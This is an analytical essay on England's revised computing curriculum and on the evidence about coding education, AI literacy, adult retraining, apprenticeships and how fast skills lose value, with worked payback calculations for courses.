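England is revising the curriculum that made programming compulsory in 2014. The independent Curriculum and Assessment Review, which reported in 2025, found that the share of pupils taking the computer science GCSE, an exam at 16, had risen from 3 percent in its first year to 13 percent in 2024–25. Over roughly the same period, the share taking a vocational ICT award fell from 27 to 3 percent. Most of that fall happened in one year, after the government stopped counting a popular office-software certificate in school performance tables, so schools had evidently been choosing the certificate partly to improve their own results.

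Over 10,000 fewer pupils took GCSE computing in 2026 than in 2024 (Kenney, 2026, *GCSE computing entries drop by 10,000 in two years*). Myles McGinley, who runs the exam board Cambridge OCR, suggested that AI might be putting pupils off a subject he considers "more important than ever" (Tes, 2026, *AI may repel students from taking GCSE computing, exam board boss warns*).

In the *Government Response Curriculum and Assessment Review*, UK ministers accepted the review's advice. They promised to keep the important computer science content, to add digital skills and AI literacy, including how people train computers with data, and to explore a new qualification in data science and AI for older pupils. The draft curriculum appeared on 30 November 2026. Gareth (2026), in *The Playful Classroom*, a newsletter from a games-industry education programme, welcomes it for putting digital literacy and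 creative work in a strand of their own, alongside programming, and notes that girls make up only about 23 percent of those taking the current GCSE.

A broader GCSE in computing will replace the computer science GCSE. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul* that it will keep "rigorous" foundations in programming. Pupils will study a common core and then choose between digital creativity and data analysis. Zhang (2026) writes in *A new focus on data in GCSEs* that the data option covers preparing data, using statistics and judging whether results are valid, biased or reliable. Ofqual, the exam regulator, proposes in *Part 2* (2026) to assess the whole subject in three and a half hours of exams, with practical skills tested on screen.

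The changes will take years to reach pupils. According to the Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026), the consultation closes in February 2027 and schools will start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028. Teaching of the GCSE starts a year later, so the first pupils will probably sit it in 2031. The best AI models went from completing four-minute programming tasks to week-long ones in under four years. A syllabus built around the tools of 2026 would be out of date before its first exam. One that teaches pupils to question data should last longer.

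### Teaching everyone to program, so that they can check AI's code

Even if AI writes most code, somebody still has to judge whether it is right, and code review was already the bottleneck at the firms that adopted programming agents. This is a reason to train developers well, but most pupils will never be developers. For them, the case for teaching programming depends on whether they learn something useful from it about software or about reasoning in general, and research on transfer gives little reason to expect large gains in other subjects.

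Pupils also have AI tools to hand while they learn. Two experiments tested what that does to learning.

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners in Introductory Programming* (2023), Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Half of them could ask OpenAI's Codex to write code during 45 exercises. These pupils completed 15 percent more of the exercises and scored 1.8 times as high on them. They did no worse at changing code by hand, and a week later, without the tool, they did about as well as the others.

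Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, got a less encouraging result in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar Python library and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need when checking machine-written code. The AI users finished the coding only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. AI users who asked for explanations tended to score better than those who let the assistant write the code.

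The difference probably comes from how much people practised without help. Kazemitabaar and colleagues followed each writing exercise with one that pupils had to do by hand, whereas Shen and Tamkin's volunteers could let the assistant do everything. Both experiments were small and short. They support letting pupils use AI while requiring them to regularly read, change and repair code on their own.

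How a course presents the subject also matters. Long and Takahashi (2026), in *Can Curricular Reform Close the STEM Gender Gap?*, studied an American science and engineering college that redesigned its required first computing course in 2006. The college kept the basics of programming but moved the emphasis from technical foundations to uses in science and society. It put experienced students in a separate class and began with a language new to everyone. Women became 12.1 percentage points more likely to major in computer science, relative to men, and grades did not fall. Women's earnings in their first jobs rose by about 17 percent relative to men's, and about half that gain came from fewer women going straight to graduate school.

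The college admitted only 160 to 220 students a year, all of whom had chosen to study science or engineering. The men are also an imperfect comparison group because they took the new course too. Even so, the result is good evidence that a first course can teach less technical detail without harming the students who go further. England now plans roughly this kind of course.

The evidence therefore supports a fairly short programming course for everyone, with more for pupils who want it, but not long compulsory courses. The Maryland gains came from students who chose the subject, and most of them took only one course.

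### AI literacy instead of programming

No study has yet shown that AI literacy lessons improve what people can do at work, although replacing programming with them is appealing because nearly all pupils will use AI and few will write software. There is also no agreed test of AI literacy. The OECD plans to include the subject in its PISA tests of 15-year-olds for the first time in 2029.

Writing good instructions for a chatbot may turn out to be a short-lived skill, like the office software skills taught in England's old ICT lessons. Ministers scrapped those lessons partly because they were dull and soon out of date. Software companies also try to make their products easy to use without lessons, which is probably why the boom in desktop publishing jobs that BLS expected never came.

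Lessons on how models learn from data, why they produce false information and how to test an answer should stay useful for longer. But checking an AI system's work depends in large part on knowing the subject. A pupil who knows no history cannot spot the error in a generated essay about the Corn Laws, however well they understand neural networks. This supports spending a few hours on how AI works and using AI within other subjects, as Estonia does, but not cutting the time those subjects get.

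### How long skills keep their value

David Deming and Kadeem Noray studied how quickly technical skills go out of date in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020). They used online job adverts from 2007 to 2019 to measure changes in the skills each occupation requires, and found that these changed fastest in technical jobs. They also found that computer science and engineering graduates start on much higher pay than other graduates, but this advantage shrinks quickly. In a 2018 version of the paper, they estimated that it falls by more than half in the first decade after college.

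Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. Suppose experience adds $5,000 a year to what any worker can earn, but outdated skills subtract $1,000 a year in a slow-changing field and $4,000 in a fast-changing one. Pay then grows by $4,000 a year in the first field and $1,000 in the second, so if the fast-changing field starts $20,000 ahead, it loses its lead in just under seven years. Experienced workers in fast-changing fields compete with new graduates who have learned the latest tools, and Deming and Noray found that many of them move to other occupations.

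Starting salaries, which featured heavily in the campaign for coding, exaggerate what a technical course is worth over a career, because the earnings advantage shrinks. Graduates in other subjects catch up partly by becoming managers or lawyers. The shrinking advantage does not make a computing degree a bad choice, because the graduate has already earned more for years.

In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), Eric Hanushek, Guido Schwerdt and colleagues used a survey of adults in 11 countries to compare how likely people with general and vocational educations were to have a job at different ages. General education teaches skills that are useful in many jobs, such as reading and mathematics, while vocational education prepares people for a particular one. People with a vocational education were more likely to have a job when young,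 but their advantage shrank with age. In countries with large apprenticeship systems, such as Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, it had become a disadvantage by about age 50.

The survey covered people of all ages in the 1990s and did not follow anyone through life. The older vocational workers had trained decades earlier, when the courses and the pupils taking them may have been quite different.

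Studies with better comparison groups are less favourable to general education. Hanna Virtanen and Mikko Silliman's *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (2022) compares Finnish applicants who narrowly got into a vocational school with those who narrowly missed. Admission to the vocational track raised annual income by 7 percent at age 33. The gain showed no sign of fading, and the vocational students were no more likely to be in jobs at risk of automation. Caroline Hall's *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?* (2016) examines a Swedish reform that added a year and more academic content to vocational courses. The longer courses did not protect people from unemployment in the 2008–10 recession, and pupils with low grades may have done worse.

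These results don't directly contradict Hanushek and colleagues, since age 33 is well before 50. But they are a reason not to push teenagers who want practical training into academic courses. The evidence for general skills best supports giving every pupil a solid grounding before they specialise and including broad skills in vocational courses, much as the 1966 Commission recommended. It offers weaker support for abolishing specific training, which gets many young people their first job.

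### Retraining later in life

The United States funds most of its retraining for adults under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million WIOA participants' records, mostly from between 2017 and 2023. They scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to the change in pay and to whether the new work was less routine than the old.

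Few participants moved into different work. About 27 percent returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. But only about 5 percent had received formal training. The rest got lighter help, such as job matching and careers advice, so the overall result is mainly evidence about that kind of help.

About 76 percent of the people who received training earned more afterwards. They had started out earning roughly half as much as other participants, often after a difficult period, so many would probably have recovered anyway. Around 39 percent moved into jobs with fewer routine office tasks and 29 percent into jobs with fewer routine manual ones, compared with about 22 percent of people without training. The gap of about 17 points for office tasks is larger than the "slight" increase Jacobs and Canedy describe, but it may reflect who signs up for training.

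Only about 1 percent of the records show a person's occupation both before and after the programme, and those probably come from the better-run local offices. The scores also leave out people who found no work, so they make the programme look better than it was.

Low spending may be one reason for the disappointing results. WIOA training vouchers go to about 200,000 people a year and cost about $500 million in total, or $2,500 each. Year Up, which did raise earnings, spends $28,290 per student. Voucher holders must also choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable figures on how past students fared.

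Moving to less routine work would protect people from older kinds of software, but not necessarily from AI. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Benjamin Hyman and colleagues (2025) used 1.6 million spells of WIOA training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who had received only help with job hunting. Training raised the earnings of workers from AI-exposed occupations, though by 25 percent less than it did for other workers. Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

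This finding raises doubts about the American executive order, which encourages states to spend WIOA youth money on AI skills. It does not test that policy directly, because the training took place before today's AI tools existed and most of the trainees were adults. But it does not support the idea that people whose jobs AI threatens should train for jobs that use AI.

Age is another obstacle. According to Jacobs and Canedy, 65 percent of participants aged 20 to 24 had a positive outcome, compared with 47 percent of those aged 60 to 64. Older workers also have fewer years left to recover the cost of a course.

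For these workers, wage insurance may be a better use of money. Until 2022 the United States offered it to people aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If they took a new job that paid less, the government made up half the difference for two years, up to a total of $10,000. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that the scheme got people back to work sooner and raised their total earnings over the long run. Unlike training, wage insurance does not require anyone to predict which occupations will grow.

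### Apprenticeships and first jobs

The same WIOA records allow a rough comparison between kinds of training. The table gives the share of people who came out ahead on Jacobs and Canedy's index. The last column gives an estimate of how many usable records each figure is based on.

| Kind of help | Came out ahead | Usable records |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58% | about 126,000 |
| Occupational skills courses | 59% | about 46,000 |
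| On-the-job training | 61% | about 15,000 |
| Courses customised for an employer | 71% | about 2,400 |
| Registered apprenticeship | 71% | about 1,900 |
| Job-readiness training | 73% | about 56 |

The results for employer-led training look good, though the highest figure is almost meaningless because it is based on so few people. But apprentices' average score for the change in pay was 0.10, the same as for people with no training, and on average their work became no less routine. A larger share of apprentices gained, but typically by small amounts. Employers also choose their apprentices, which explains part of the 13-point difference. The randomized trials of Year Up and Per Scholas are better evidence that training closely tied to employers works.

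The case for subsidising first jobs is stronger now that firms are hiring fewer young developers and have less reason to train them. After the 2008 recession, Britain's Future Jobs Fund paid employers to give unemployed young people six-month jobs. The government's 2012 evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely than similar young people to be in unsubsidised work. The comparison group was not randomly assigned, and the results may not apply to software firms because many of the jobs were in charities and local councils.

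The main danger of a hiring subsidy is that it pays for jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a government pays firms $10,000 for each of 1,000 junior hires, and the firms would have hired 700 of those people without it. The scheme costs $10 million and creates 300 jobs, so each extra job costs about $33,000. Paying only firms that increase their junior hiring would reduce the waste, though firms can find ways around such rules.

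Subsidies also work best when employers choose the occupations. The executive order's goals for apprenticeships "in AI-related occupations" require officials to guess which jobs will be in demand, and the coding campaign relied on the same kind of guess. If Hanushek and colleagues are right about employment after 50, apprenticeships should follow a broad education, not replace it.

### What a shrinking gain does to the decision

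Someone considering a course has to guess how large its benefits will be and how long they will last. In the earlier illustration, a course that cost $30,000, including lost pay, and raised earnings by $8,000 a year paid for itself in 3.75 years, if the gain lasted that long.

Now suppose that the gain shrinks by 25 percent a year, because the skills go out of date or AI takes over the work. The student gains $8,000 in the first year, $6,000 in the second and $4,500 in the third, a total of $18,500 by the time a lasting gain would have brought in $24,000. It takes about 9.6 years to recover the $30,000. If the gain shrinks by a fraction s each year, the total can never exceed

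total gain = first-year gain ÷ s

At 30 percent a year, that is $8,000 ÷ 0.3, or about $26,700, so the student never gets the money back.

| Yearly fall in the gain | Most the course can ever add | Years to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 3.75 |
| 7% | $114,300 | 4.2 |
| 20% | $40,000 | 6.2 |
| 25% | $32,000 | 9.6 |
| 30% | $26,700 | never |

The 7 percent row roughly matches the rate at which Deming and Noray found the pay advantage of computing and engineering graduates shrinking. At that rate, obsolescence adds only about five months to the wait. Technical skills of the past 20 years went out of date faster than skills in other subjects, but not nearly fast enough to make a course with a good first-year gain a mistake. A much faster decline could change that, and nobody has measured how fast the value of programming skills is falling now.

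The course never pays for itself if the gain shrinks by more than about 27 percent a year, which is the first-year gain divided by the cost ($8,000 ÷ $30,000). Cutting the cost therefore does more to protect students than a better forecast would. If the course cost $10,000, for example because it took place in the evenings, it would pay for itself in about 1.3 years even if the gain shrank by 30 percent a year. Short, cheap or subsidised courses are safer when the future is hard to predict, provided that they produce a gain, which many do not.

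### Growing demand for software, or no safe skills

Some people think these worries about coding are overdone. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2025 that advice not to learn to code would be seen as some of the worst career advice ever given. He argued that each time programming became easier, as when keyboards replaced punched cards, more people did it. BLS makes a similar argument about cheaper software, and still expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent by 2035. Fewer students are choosing computing, so those who do may face less competition.

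This argument is strong for people who would enjoy the work and can study it in depth. It is weaker for compulsory lessons, since the occupation is growing but its roughly 1.7 million jobs employ only about one American worker in a hundred. Ng's historical examples also involve tools that needed a person to operate them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In 2024 he told a summit in Dubai, which had launched One Million Arab Coders seven years earlier, that the industry's aim was that nobody should have to program.

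At the other extreme are people who expect no skill to be safe for long. The AI Futures Project, for example, thinks AI could beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. A student starting a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would graduate in 2030. If the group is right, general skills would lose their market value along with specific ones. Research on past careers would not apply, because in every decade it covers, people could move into other work.

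A real chance that AI will overtake everyone does not by itself make education a bad investment. Suppose the $30,000 course raises earnings by $8,000 a year, for ten years if AI progresses slowly but for only two if AI overtakes everyone. The student would gain $80,000 in the first case and $16,000 in the second, so the course is worth its price on average unless the chance of the second is above about 78 percent. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed put the chance of their most rapid scenario at 14 percent. But a student who borrowed the money could still end up $14,000 short. For such students, a loan with repayments that depend on income would matter more than the choice of subject.

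If machines did most work better than people, retraining could not help much either, because there would be few jobs to train for. Jacobs and Canedy suggest that some workers might already benefit more from direct payments or from programmes that do not assume there will be work.
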